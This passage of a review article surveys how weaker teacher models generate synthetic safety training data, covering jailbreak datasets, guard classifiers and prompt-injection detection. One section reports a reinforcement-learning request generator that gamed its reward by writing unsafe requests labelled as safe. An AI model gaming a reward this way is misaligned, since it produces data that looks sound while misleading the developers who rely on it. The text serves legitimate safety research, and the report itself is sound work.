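# Synthetic Safety Training Data from Weaker Teacher Models

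## What a teacher model supplies and what makes it weak

Synthetic safety training data is text that one language model, the teacher, writes, labels or repairs. Developers use it to train another model, the student, to refuse harmful requests while still helping with harmless ones. A teacher may supply requests, answers, judgements of which of two answers is safer, documents about good behaviour, or reasoning traces, which are the step-by-step text that some models produce before a final answer. Much of the appeal is the low price. In *Lecture 7* of his course on training language models after pretraining, Lambert estimates that a human preference judgement costs from $1 to $10 or more, while a model's judgement costs less than a cent.

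Many developers use a teacher well below the frontier (the most capable models of the day), although the best available model is the obvious choice. The teacher is usually an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, subject to any conditions in its licence. Whether such a teacher is good enough depends on its job and on the meaning of "weak teacher" and "good data", which researchers define in more than one way.

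### One request through the pipeline

Both people and models can write harmful requests, such as the one for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi that *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used as its worked example. Bai and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, had 42,496 attack prompts from crowdworkers and obtained another 140,335 by showing a pretrained model a few examples and letting it continue.

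Next the teacher answers the request. A model trained only to be helpful may well comply with a harmful request, and the one in the wifi example did, recommending a made-up app. So developers steer the teacher. Bai and colleagues had the model criticise and rewrite its own draft. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, start from requests labelled by category, such as violence or privacy violations, and show the teacher the written safety policy for that category. The teacher then produces a reasoning trace and an answer. They delete the policy from the record, so the student sees only the request, the trace and the answer, and has to learn the rules from how the teacher applied them.

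A judge then scores the answer. Pathmanathan and Huang use Llama-3-Guard-8B, an open-weight classifier that marks text as safe or unsafe. Based on the score, a filter keeps the record if the teacher explained that breaking into a network is illegal and suggested asking the neighbour for the password, and removes it if the teacher gave instructions.

The student trains on what is left, most simply by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means training it to reproduce the example answers. For a dataset D of requests x and answers y, SFT adjusts the student's parameters θ to minimise

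$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log p_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where p_θ(y | x) is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's answer. Nothing in the formula refers to safety or truth. An error that gets past the filter counts as a correct answer, and the teacher's habits of phrasing and length count too.

Lambert shows that SFT on teacher text minimises the cross-entropy H(q, p), where q is the teacher's distribution over texts and p is the student's. This equals H(q) + D_KL(q‖p), the teacher's entropy plus the divergence of the student from the teacher. The teacher is fixed, so training can reduce only the divergence, which is largest where the teacher often writes something that the student would almost never write. SFT therefore pushes the student to assign more probability to all such text.

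A second difficulty is that the student trains on the teacher's sentences but later has to continue its own. One odd word can take it into a context that the training data never contained, where the next error is more likely. Lambert borrows an analysis of imitation learning in which the expected loss can grow with the square of the text's length, though he warns that the comparison is an analogy. The distribution gap, meaning how far the training text differs from what the student would write itself, therefore matters as well as the content. Self-generated data, which the student writes before the safety training, keeps that gap small. *ThinkSafe* (2026), which uses such data, measures the gap by perplexity, meaning how improbable a text is under the student before that training.

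Other kinds of training use the same pipeline with a different last step. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses preference pairs, each with two answers to the same request, one marked chosen and the other rejected. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Midtraining uses documents instead of conversations and comes between the main pretraining and training on conversations.

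### Weaker than what

A teacher can be weaker than the frontier, weaker than the student, or weaker than some other teacher that the developer could have used. A teacher that is weak in one of these senses may not be weak in another. Pathmanathan and Huang trained students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on reasoning traces from teachers of 1.5 to 70 billion. Their smallest teacher is weaker than the other teachers, but whether it is weaker than the student depends on the student, since it has three times the parameters of the smallest student and about a tenth of those of the largest. Training on its traces reduced the large students' utility, which is performance on ordinary tasks (here school mathematics and general knowledge). The 14-billion student lost 48–57% of its utility, a larger loss than a developer would have predicted from trying this teacher only on the smallest student. Part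 of the difference may arise because a small student presumably scores lower to begin with and has less to lose.

In the same experiments, larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training requests, but the safety of the students did not consistently increase with the size or capability of their teachers. Some weaker teachers produced safer students, though those students had lower utility.

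*Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) compared four teachers for a vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text. It ran the same data pipeline with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini-3-pro, each of which wrote prompts for threat-related images and answers to questions about the images. The student trained on data from GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the four, gave the fewest harmful answers, apparently because that teacher's image prompts were more focused and its answers shorter. The test was small, with 60 images per teacher, one student and one benchmark. It is evidence about which teacher to pick for a 7-billion-parameter student, but it doesn't show what happens when a student is more capable than its teacher.

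Which teacher produces better data can depend on whether the teachers get equal compute or write equal numbers of solutions. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) compared teachers on mathematics using equal compute. The compute needed to generate a token is roughly proportional to a model's parameter count, so a 9-billion-parameter model can write three solutions with the compute a 27-billion-parameter model needs for one. With three solutions per problem from the small model and one from the large model, a separate 7-billion-parameter student did 6% better in relative terms on the small model's data, and the large model itself did 5.8% better on that data than on its own. With one solution from each, the small model's data was worse. Bansal and colleagues could also discard every solution with a wrong final answer because mathematics problems come with answer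 keys, which harmful requests lack. Without the keys, the large model's data was slightly better, although in a second pair of teachers, Gemini-1.5-Flash and Gemini-1.5-Pro, the cheaper model's data was still better. It is therefore uncertain how far the small model's advantage at equal compute carries over to safety data.

A student can also serve as its own teacher, but the evidence conflicts on whether a larger teacher does better. *ThinkSafe* found that larger teachers did not uniformly improve the balance between safety and reasoning. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) found data from much stronger teachers clearly better than self-generated data on all four of its safety benchmarks. The larger teachers in *ThinkSafe* had at most 8 billion parameters, while one of those in *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* had 235 billion and had to analyse how attacks work as well as decline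 them. Because the teachers differed this much, neither result refutes the other, and I would not treat either as a general rule.

Lambert holds that synthetic data for post-training only worked once models of GPT-4's class arrived, and that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were too unreliable to write or supervise it. If so, a teacher needs a fixed level of ability, which small models can reach in time. Bansal and colleagues surveyed 17 open models and found that those with 1 to 9 billion parameters were improving at mathematics faster than those with 20 to 80 billion. A teacher far behind the current frontier may already be well above the level Lambert describes.

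### Two meanings of data quality

There are two ways to judge training data. A person or a judge model can read each record and decide whether the answer is correct, clear and safe, or researchers can train a student model on the data and measure how it behaves. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests that draw a harmful answer, so lower is safer. Test sets often include jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's training. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, and utility is how useful the student's answers are. A low ASR alone is easy to achieve because, as Bai and colleagues remark, an assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but useless. Their earlier assistant had drifted toward evasive answers because crowdworkers had rewarded them.

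Data with many errors can still train a student well. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write instructions and answers and then trained GPT-3 on them. An expert who checked 200 examples found that 58% of the answers were acceptable and only 54% of the examples were valid in every part. Yet the student's score on unseen tasks rose from 6.8 to 39.9. Many of the faulty answers were partly right or had the correct format, and GPT-3 mostly needed to learn format, since it tended to ramble and continue past the end of an answer. Bansal and colleagues found a milder version of this. In one human check, the weaker model's solutions reached the right answer by wrong reasoning more often than the stronger model's, by 7 percentage points, but students trained on them reasoned no worse than the stronger model's students.

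Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, compared 20 teachers across five students and found that a larger model was often a worse teacher than a smaller one from the same family. Gemma-2-9b-it beat Gemma-2-27b-it for almost every student. One student with 4 billion parameters scored an average of 5.7 when trained on answers from GPT-4 and 16.2 when trained on answers from the open-weight Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The grading may explain some of that gap, since GPT-4's answers were shorter and Xu and colleagues suspect that the automatic graders gave longer answers higher scores. The usual measures of quality, difficulty and length did not predict which teacher would do well. A score that also included the student's average loss on the teacher's answers, in effect the distribution gap, was a better predictor than nearly all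 of them.

Xu and colleagues tested general instruction-following rather than safety. *Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators* (2024) introduced a benchmark for comparing models as data generators, and likewise found that a model's problem-solving skill was not the main thing that made it a good one. Measures taken from the data itself explained only about a third of the variation in how well models generated data (R² = 0.325).

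With safety data, the two meanings can diverge in more ways. Suppose a judge passes every answer in a dataset, and every answer is a polite refusal. The student sees no examples of helping, so it may refuse a question about securing the user's own wifi. Checking records one at a time won't reveal this problem, because it lies in what the dataset lacks. Bai and colleagues guarded against it by mixing in answers to 135,296 ordinary requests. Safety data can also damage skills unrelated to refusing. When *ThinkSafe* swapped safety data between two models of similar size, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B became 14.3 percentage points safer, but Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points on reasoning.

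Even measurements of a student's behaviour depend on a judgment of its answers. Pathmanathan and Huang use the same Llama Guard classifier to filter the training data and to count the student's harmful answers. The classifier takes little effort to run and is consistent, but any kind of harmful answer it misses can enter the training set and then go uncounted in the attack success rate (ASR).

### What the early results led people to expect

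*Self-Instruct* and *Constitutional AI* both appeared in December 2022. For *Self-Instruct*, Wang and colleagues began with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. At each step they showed GPT-3 eight instructions from the growing pool, asked for new ones, and discarded any that overlapped too closely with an existing one. This produced about 52,000 instructions, and GPT-3 trained on them scored within a point of InstructGPT-001, for which OpenAI had used private user data and human annotation. The result encouraged the hope that a model could improve by training on its own noisy output, without a better model to copy. It also fits poorly with Lambert's threshold, though a student that starts at 6.8 is easy to help. However, the student improved by a further 10% when InstructGPT-003 rewrote the answers, which was a reason to prefer strong teachers, and developers mostly did. *Principle-Driven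 Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) recounts that the Alpaca dataset combined the *Self-Instruct* method with answers from a stronger OpenAI model, text-davinci-003.

*Constitutional AI* applied the idea to safety. Bai and colleagues replaced human labels for harm with 16 written principles and a model that applied them to revise answers and to choose the less harmful of two. On 438 test comparisons, larger models picked the better answer more often, and the trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would match preference models trained on human labels. These results suggested that a model could replace human labels for harm but that it should be a large one, which was discouraging for the use of weak teachers.

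In May 2023, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues cast doubt on strong teachers as well in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of mostly ChatGPT conversations. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the students had not improved on benchmarks of knowledge, coding and problem solving, and some had got worse. One 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on factual questions fell from 17% to 10%. The students had learned ChatGPT's style instead, and the share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Narrow imitation worked better, and training the same 7-billion-parameter model on 6,000 examples of factual questions and answers raised its accuracy to 22%.

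That paper's finding on safety was more encouraging. Students became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's output, because they learned to abstain where ChatGPT abstained. If refusing is more a matter of style than of knowledge, a fairly weak teacher with the right style may be able to pass it on. Gudibande and colleagues did not test this idea, since their teacher was far stronger than its students. A toxicity score is also weak evidence of how well a student resists deliberate attacks.

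## Generating harmful requests for training

A teacher model needs harmful requests to answer. Real ones are scarce, and *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) adds that they may contain sensitive material from users, whose privacy developers must protect. Developers therefore have models write many of the requests. In much of the research on generating them, the student is a guard classifier like Llama Guard, which checks requests before the chat model reads them.

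### Harmful requests, lookalikes and unsafe answers

A student model that refuses a question about securing the user's own wifi may be reacting to the question's words rather than its purpose. Words such as "malware" and "fraud" also appear in journalism, legal analysis and victim support, and *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on an open-weight guard classifier, attributes much over-refusal to such cases. The remedy is to add harmless requests that use the same vocabulary as harmful ones. HaloGuard's developers generated a harmless counterpart for every harmful subcategory in their policy.

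A harmless request that resembles a harmful one is useful only if a model might wrongly refuse it. For *The Safety Operator* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 200 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, each 12 to 14 words long. The researchers ruled out harmless requests with an explicit protective purpose, such as a question about preventing an attack, because models almost never refuse those. They asked for educational, narrative or ambiguous wording instead, and models refused about 18–20% of the resulting harmless requests.

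Some training methods also need unsafe answers. A preference pair has to contain a rejected answer, and *STAIR* (2025) took most of its rejected answers from an existing dataset, with refusals from GPT-4o as the chosen answers. For 3,000 jailbreak requests that came without answers, the student model wrote the rejected ones. A classifier that checks a chat model's output also needs examples of harmful output.

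WildJailbreak, a public dataset from 2024, contains both plain and disguised harmful requests. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) reports that GPT-4 wrote 50,050 plain harmful requests in 13 risk categories. The dataset relied mainly on GPT-4, but Mixtral-8×7B, a weaker open-weight model, helped disguise such requests with two to seven jailbreak tactics each, which gave 82,728 items after filtering. Another 78,710 requests use the same disguises but are harmless, so a student can't just learn to refuse whatever looks like a jailbreak.

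### Coverage, realism, variety and labels

A student may never learn to refuse a type of harm that the training set leaves out. HaloGuard's developers divided their policy into 2,940 subcategories and generated data for each, while earlier open guards had only about 9 to 14 categories. Their smaller classifier, with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 90.9 out of 100 on seven benchmarks, higher than open guards with up to 27 billion parameters. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful requests that are flagged.) Because the score reflects the whole method, we can't tell from it how much the fine categories contributed.

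Realism is harder to achieve. Requests that a model writes freely tend to be clean and uniform in style, and *HaloGuard 1.0* warns that a classifier can look accurate on them and then do worse on real traffic. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) measured how much realism helps. They built guards for two financial applications at JPMorgan Chase, one against prompt injection (attempts to override an application's instructions) and one against off-topic questions. A generator model wrote unsafe queries from a definition and some real, harmless queries. A second model compared a real query with a synthetic one, identified the synthetic one and explained its choice. A third model used that explanation to rewrite the generator's prompt, and the cycle repeated until the prompt stopped improving.

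Lakara and colleagues then trained the same 1-billion-parameter guard on the refined data and on data from a single pass, and tested both versions on real queries that people had labelled. Refinement raised macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe queries, from 0.86 to 0.92 for prompt injection and from 0.45 to 0.66 for off-topic questions. A guard that passed all 200 queries in the off-topic test would have scored about 0.44, because 154 of them were safe, so the guard had learned almost nothing about off-topic questions from the single-pass data. One possible reason is that every unsafe training query was synthetic and every safe one was real. A guard could then separate the two by style, which doesn't help when the unsafe queries are also real. The off-topic test had only 46 unsafe queries, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

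Another way to make requests realistic is to start from text that people wrote. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) used a model to turn harmful web text into dialogues in which a user makes a request and an assistant declines and explains why. It used GPT-4o to improve the rephrasing prompts but chose Llama-3.1-8B to do the rephrasing because it offered the best balance of speed, fluency and depth.

Variety among the generated requests matters because near-copies add little. In *HarmAug*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) added 100,000 harmful requests from a 2-billion-parameter model to an existing dataset, and the number of topic clusters rose from 65 to 332. The classifier trained on this data kept improving as they added requests, but by less each time, and they suspect the reason is redundancy among the requests.

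Generated requests can be mislabelled, because a model asked to write a harmful request may write a harmless one, or the reverse, and the request still gets the label the developer intended. Existing benchmarks may contain labelling errors too. HaloGuard's developers say that most of the harmful requests their classifier appeared to miss were mislabelled, though they were judging their own classifier's failures.

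### Teachers that decline to write the material

A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may also refuse to write them, even if it is a weak model. When Lee and colleagues directly asked Gemma-1.1-2b-it, which has only 2 billion parameters, for harmful requests, it complied in 13% of 10,000 attempts. Refusals waste compute, but their effect on the data matters more. The requests the model does write may lean toward milder subjects, leaving gaps in coverage where the harm is most serious, and a refusal that slips into the dataset can end up as a training request.

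Few others can copy Anthropic's solution, which uses a helpful-only model that Anthropic trained for helpfulness but not for harmlessness. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) gave this model a written list of restricted subjects, such as obtaining restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry. The model wrote requests across the list, then harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model removed any refusals. Adding classifiers trained on this and other data raised the system's refusal rate from 14% to over 95% on jailbreak attempts not seen in training, while refusals on ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points.

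An organisation without its own helpful-only model can use open-weight models that others have released with fewer restrictions. These may be more useful for this task than a much stronger model that refuses. However, GPT-4, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 have all written harmful requests for research datasets, so the advantage depends on what the developer needs. It is probably greatest for unsafe answers, because they can do harm by themselves and requests usually can't.

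### A guardrail built with open generators

In July 2025, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple published one of the fuller tests of less restricted generators, *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*. They trained a guard classifier with 300 million parameters. People wrote the first examples, including borderline ones. Language models then expanded the list of harmful concepts, placed them in realistic queries and varied the style. The team used ordinary models for safe queries and uncensored ones for unsafe queries. Its main query generator was Dolphin, an openly available variant of Mixtral-8×7B. The resulting dataset had a million queries, half of them safe.

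Adding all the synthetic queries to the original training data raised the classifier's F1 on four benchmarks: from 0.63 to 0.65 on OpenAI Moderation, 0.49 to 0.55 on ToxicChat, 0.85 to 0.88 on HarmBench and 0.83 to 0.86 on WildGuard. Without filtering, F1 on ToxicChat was highest, at 0.59, with only 100,000 synthetic queries, but the same number lowered F1 on WildGuard to 0.78. Keeping only the synthetic queries that resembled real ones raised F1 on ToxicChat much more, to 0.77.

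Ilin and colleagues at Apple claim to beat earlier results from Lee and colleagues on HarmBench and WildGuard. The results aren't directly comparable, because Lee and colleagues tested on requests together with answers, while the Apple team used requests alone. HarmBench as the Apple team used it also contains no safe requests, so a classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

The second half of the study set the generator against the classifier. The team ranked the training examples by the classifier's loss, discarded the worst 20% as probable errors, and kept those of the rest that were harder than average. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Dolphin model on these hard examples, had it write 10,000 new ones, and trained the classifier again. In a further variant they trained the generator by reinforcement learning, with the classifier's loss as the reward, so that the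 generator earned more for requests that the classifier got wrong. The objective was

$$J=\sum_{i} R_i\,\min\{\max\{\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon\},\,1+\epsilon\}-\beta K,$$

where R_i is the reward for request i compared with the rest of its batch, ρ_i is the request's probability under the new generator divided by its probability under the previous one, and K is the divergence between the two generators. Holding ρ_i between 1 − ε and 1 + ε limits how much the generator gains from a large change in one step, and the last term, with β = 0.01, penalises it for drifting from its previous version.

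The table shows the classifier's scores on ToxicChat, the benchmark where the team most wanted to improve performance. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, summarises performance across all thresholds for flagging a request, while F1 depends on a single threshold.

| Training of the classifier | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned existing datasets | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Plus 10,000 requests from the fine-tuned generator | 0.57 | 0.78 |
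| Plus requests after reinforcement learning | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| After a second round of reinforcement learning | 0.47 | 0.69 |

Fine-tuning the generator improved the classifier's ranking of requests but lowered its F1 score by 11 points, and reinforcement learning added nothing. The team found the cause by reading the generated text. The reward measured only how wrong the classifier was, and the easiest way to increase that error was to produce wrong labels, so the generator learned to write unsafe requests when asked for safe ones and vice versa. One supposedly safe request was for a way to manipulate people into believing that something was happening.

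The generator collapsed under less constrained reinforcement learning methods. Once it had moved too far from the original model, it repeated the same few code comments or produced long strings of "and" and hash signs. It collapsed quickly when the rewards lacked diversity. (Models trained on one another's output over several generations can collapse in a different way.) A simple check for repetition would catch most of this gibberish, but fluent requests with the wrong label are more dangerous because they look like good data. The generator's modest ability doesn't seem to cause either failure, and a stronger generator with the same reward might well find the same loophole sooner.

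### GPT-5 as the request writer

In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked a frontier model, GPT-5, for 6,000 risky requests without answers. Each request was one or two sentences long, and together they used varied pretexts and covered categories such as fraud, weapons and cyber abuse. The final set had about 5,000 harmful requests and 3,000 harmless ones, which GPT-5 also generated.

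Their students were six reasoning models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. ASR fell from 26–67% to 3–7% on StrongReject, a benchmark of plainly harmful requests, and from 51–64% to 14–25% on the disguised requests of WildJailbreak. Much of this drop came from the training method, which added a separate signal that pushed the student to decide whether to refuse before it began to reason. When Chen and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter student on the same data with ordinary SFT, without that signal, ASR still fell from 66% to 11% on StrongReject but only from 64% to 54% on WildJailbreak. Training on short requests with a single pretext may not prepare a student well for long requests that combine several tactics.

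Over-refusal stayed moderate, with the six trained students refusing 7–14% of 500 harmless requests. Four refused more than before training and two refused less. But these requests came from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset with few requests that look harmful, so the test doesn't show how the students treat harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

### Whether a stronger writer makes a safer student

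Comparing the Apple study with the GPT-5 study doesn't settle this, because their students, training methods and measures all differ, and neither team tried a second writer while keeping everything else the same. No published experiment appears to have trained the same chat model separately on requests from a weak writer and from a frontier one, then compared ASR. The four-teacher test in *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* comes close, but each teacher also wrote the answers.

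*HarmAug* comes closest to directly comparing models as writers of harmful requests, but it covers only small open models, and its student is a classifier. Lee and colleagues had six models of 2 to 8 billion parameters write requests from the same prompt, labeled all the data with one guard model, and trained the same 435-million-parameter classifier on each set. Adding requests from any of the six raised average AUPRC, from 0.796 to between 0.812 and 0.836. The smallest model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, gave the best result. A less restricted variant of Llama 2 had the highest F1 and Gemma the second highest, but all six scores were within 0.01 of one another, too close to rank with confidence. The prompt may have suited Gemma best, since the team used that model for its main experiments. Within this size range, larger models brought no visible benefit.

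## Copying a teacher's safe answers

The simplest way to use a set of harmful requests is to have a teacher answer them safely and then train the student on those answers with SFT. The broadest evidence against always picking the strongest teacher comes from research on general instruction-following, which has compared far more teachers than safety research has.

### Picking a teacher by size

In their 2024 comparison, Xu and colleagues had the open-weight teachers all answer the same 100,000 instructions. They then trained five student models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on each set of answers with the same settings, so only the answers varied. GPT-based graders compared the students' answers with those of two GPT-4 versions, and each student's score was the average of its win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard benchmarks.

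Gemma-2-9b-it and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct were the best teachers. The larger Gemma did worse than the 9-billion-parameter version, Llama-3.1-405B did worse than the 70-billion one, and Qwen2.5-32B did worse than the 7-billion one. But Qwen2.5-72B was the largest model of its family in the test, so the results mean only that size is a poor guide to a teacher's quality, not that smaller teachers are better.

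GPT-4's poor result as a teacher came from a separate test on other instructions, and its short answers probably don't explain all of it. On AlpacaEval 2's length-corrected win rate, the student trained on GPT-4's answers still scored 6.6%, compared with 19.2% for the student trained on Qwen2.5-72B's.

The Qwen and Gemma students did relatively well with teachers from their own families. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma student, the best teacher of all was Gemma-2-2b-it, the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Xu and colleagues concluded that a teacher's answers must suit the student as well as be good, and they combined the two requirements in a compatibility-adjusted reward (CAR):

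$$\mathrm{CAR}(D_i,\theta)=\frac{r(D_i)}{1+\beta\,L(D_i,\theta)}$$

Here r(D_i) is the average score that a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer, gives to the answers of teacher i. L(D_i, θ) is the student's average loss on those answers before training, which measures the distribution gap, and β sets how heavily the gap counts. With β = 3, the value they used, a teacher with a reward of 10 and a loss of 1 scores 10/4 = 2.5. A teacher with a reward of 9 and a loss of 0.7 scores 9/3.1 ≈ 2.9 and wins despite its worse answers. (The formula makes sense only for positive rewards, since dividing a negative reward by a larger number improves it.)

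CAR predicted the real ranking of teachers well, with an average rank correlation of 0.889 across the five students, where 1 would be perfect. The best of three reward models reached 0.871 on its own, while the student's perplexity on the answers reached only 0.432. Most of CAR's success therefore comes from measuring quality with a good reward model, and accounting for compatibility adds a little.

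Feuer and Hegde (2025), in *WILDCHAT-50M*, built a much larger collection of answers from more than 50 open-weight models with 0.5 to 104 billion parameters. Each model generated answers in over a million conversations that began with real users' messages. Training a student on every set would have cost too much, so they compared six of the models as teachers, training the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 250,000 conversations from each.

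The choice of teacher had a large effect on chat quality. On AlpacaEval 2, the student scored 41.0 with Qwen2.5-72B as its teacher and 13.4 with Command R+, the largest of the six teachers at 104 billion parameters. With Llama-3.1-8B it scored 21.1, close to the 24.9 it scored with the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. On three of the nine benchmarks, the best teacher had fewer than 10 billion parameters, although its lead was within the margin of error. Mixing answers from several teachers was no better than the average result from using each teacher alone.

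Feuer and Hegde also found that students copied their teachers' formatting almost exactly. The two students used headings, bold text and lists at 0.91 and 1.05 times their teachers' rates, even though the students' own rates differed by a factor of 2.6. Skills transferred less reliably. Knowing which of two teachers was better on a benchmark predicted which student would be better only half the time, no better than chance. This agrees with what Gudibande and colleagues found when they trained models to imitate ChatGPT. Neither comparison measured safety, but the results suggest that a student can easily learn how a teacher refuses and may not learn how the teacher decides whether to refuse.

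### Closer teachers with less accurate data

Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Continually Post-Training Small Models via Synthetic Self-Distillation*, tested compatibility more directly. They wanted to teach small chat models (Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters) new skills without damaging their existing ones. Each training example began with a question and a correct worked answer. A teacher rewrote the answer in its own words, and the researchers discarded any rewrite whose final answer had changed and trained the student on the rest. Like Xu and colleagues, they measured the distribution gap by the student's loss on the teacher's text before training.

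Two of the teachers were slightly larger Qwen2.5 models. The other two were much stronger but came from outside the Qwen2.5 family. The table gives the accuracy of each teacher's rewrites before filtering and the students' test scores, averaged over the three sizes.

| Teacher | Gap, science | Data accuracy, science | Student, science | Gap, tool use | Data accuracy, tool use | Student, tool use |
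|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.995 | 99.0% | 66.8 | 0.650 | 84.1% | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.033 | 99.1% | 64.1 | 0.666 | 81.8% | 60.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.440 | 90.3% | 65.1 | 0.873 | 95.8% | 50.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.245 | 99.8% | 60.8 | 0.812 | 99.3% | 56.0 |

On tool use, where the student has to call software functions correctly, the two Qwen2.5 teachers wrote less accurate data than the stronger pair, averaging 82.9% against 97.5%. Students trained on the Qwen2.5 data still scored higher, 57.9 against 53.3, and also scored higher on science, 65.5 against 63.0. The Qwen2.5 data took far less compute to generate.

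The advantage holds on average but not for every pair. Qwen3.5-27B beat both Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-4-31B on science. Its rewrites were less accurate than Gemma's and further from the student's own text, so neither measure explains why it beat Gemma. The accuracy figures can also mislead, because the filter removed incorrect rewrites before training. An inaccurate teacher therefore left the student with fewer examples, about 17% fewer on tool use, but did not teach it errors. Filtering out errors is harder with safety data, which has no answer key. Koh and colleagues measured only skills, so their experiments do not show whether a student trained this way refuses harmful requests.

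Their results on forgetting may matter more for safety, since a developer who trains a model to refuse doesn't want to damage its other abilities. They trained the same 3-billion-parameter model separately on each of 23 equal-sized datasets and measured how far its output distribution moved. Larger shifts tended to come with larger losses on five tests outside mathematics, with a rank correlation of −0.85. In a second experiment, they kept the problems the same and changed only the answers. The model kept the most coding ability when trained on its own correct solutions, less when trained on short solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and the least when trained on R1's full reasoning traces.

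### Safety answers the student wrote itself

If a small gap between teacher and student helps, a model should learn best from its own answers. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, used this idea to prevent a common problem, in which a chat model becomes less safe when a developer trains it on a harmless task such as school mathematics. Mixing in the model's original safety data would help, but most developers of open-weight models don't publish theirs. So Fang and colleagues prompted the chat model to write safety-related requests and then answer them. They removed odd, repeated and irrelevant requests, used a guard model to find unsafe answers, and revised those answers into refusals. One-tenth of the training examples came from this set and the rest from the new task.

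They tried the method on four chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and five tasks. After ordinary training, an average of 6.28% of Llama 3's answers to four sets of safety test requests were harmful. Mixing in the self-generated data cut this to 0.58% and barely changed accuracy on the new tasks. The rate also fell from 0.95% to 0.50% for OLMo 2, from 16.4% to 10.7% for Qwen2.5, and from 45.5% to 13.7% for Mistral.

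Data from other sources was less reliable. Aegis, a public safety dataset, helped three of the models but raised OLMo 2's rate to 2.5%. BeaverTails, another public dataset, raised Llama 3's rate to 31.6%. Fang and colleagues blame noisy, low-quality examples in such datasets, which would do harm even if their wording matched the student's. OLMo 2 allows a cleaner comparison because its developers released its original safety data. Training on that data gave a rate of 0.60%, slightly worse than training on the self-generated set.

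In a further test, Fang and colleagues trained Llama 3 on its own requests and answers without any cleaning, and the harmful rate fell only from 6.28% to 5.91%. Removing the unsafe answers lowered it to 4.99%, while revising and keeping them lowered it to 0.58%. Nearly all of the gain therefore depended on correcting the unsafe answers, which made up under 10% of what Llama 3 wrote. Fang and colleagues also drew up to half of the safety examples from the revised ones, so the student saw them more often than it would have under random sampling.

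The mathematics of SFT predicts that raw self-generated data will teach little. If the answers are plain samples from the student, the average push on its parameters at the start of training is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\,p_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so raising some lowers others, and across the student's own samples the effects cancel. When training on another task starts to change the student, the same data pulls it back toward its earlier behaviour. Raw self-generated data can therefore keep a safe model safe, but it can't make a model safer than it was. This fits OLMo 2, where the uncleaned data already gave 0.55%. Llama 3 answered 10.5% of one set of jailbreak requests harmfully before any new training, and only the revised answers could correct that.

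In training on one mathematics task, raising the share of safety data from 10% to 30% brought Llama 3's rate of harmful answers to those jailbreak requests back up from 0.86% to 8.07%. Fang and colleagues suspect that the extra data adds noise. Another possible cause is that the revised examples run out, and the anchor then outweighs the correction. The researchers measured only harmful answers and task accuracy, not over-refusal, so we don't know how much of the drop to 0.58% came from the model refusing more requests of all kinds.

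### Refusals from a safer model that made students less safe

A teacher much safer than its students can still produce training data that makes them less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to strengthen refusals in languages other than English by training three open-weight students on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 unsafe requests in ten languages. On a separate multilingual test, o1-mini had an attack success rate (ASR) of 3.1%, lower than any of the students', but every student's ASR rose after training.

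Zhang and colleagues then read the answers. Many were one-sentence refusals, but others discussed a sensitive subject carefully or steered through a role-play without crossing the line. A model acting as judge put 57% of the answers in the simple group and 33% in the careful one. The students trained again on the simple refusals alone, with these results:

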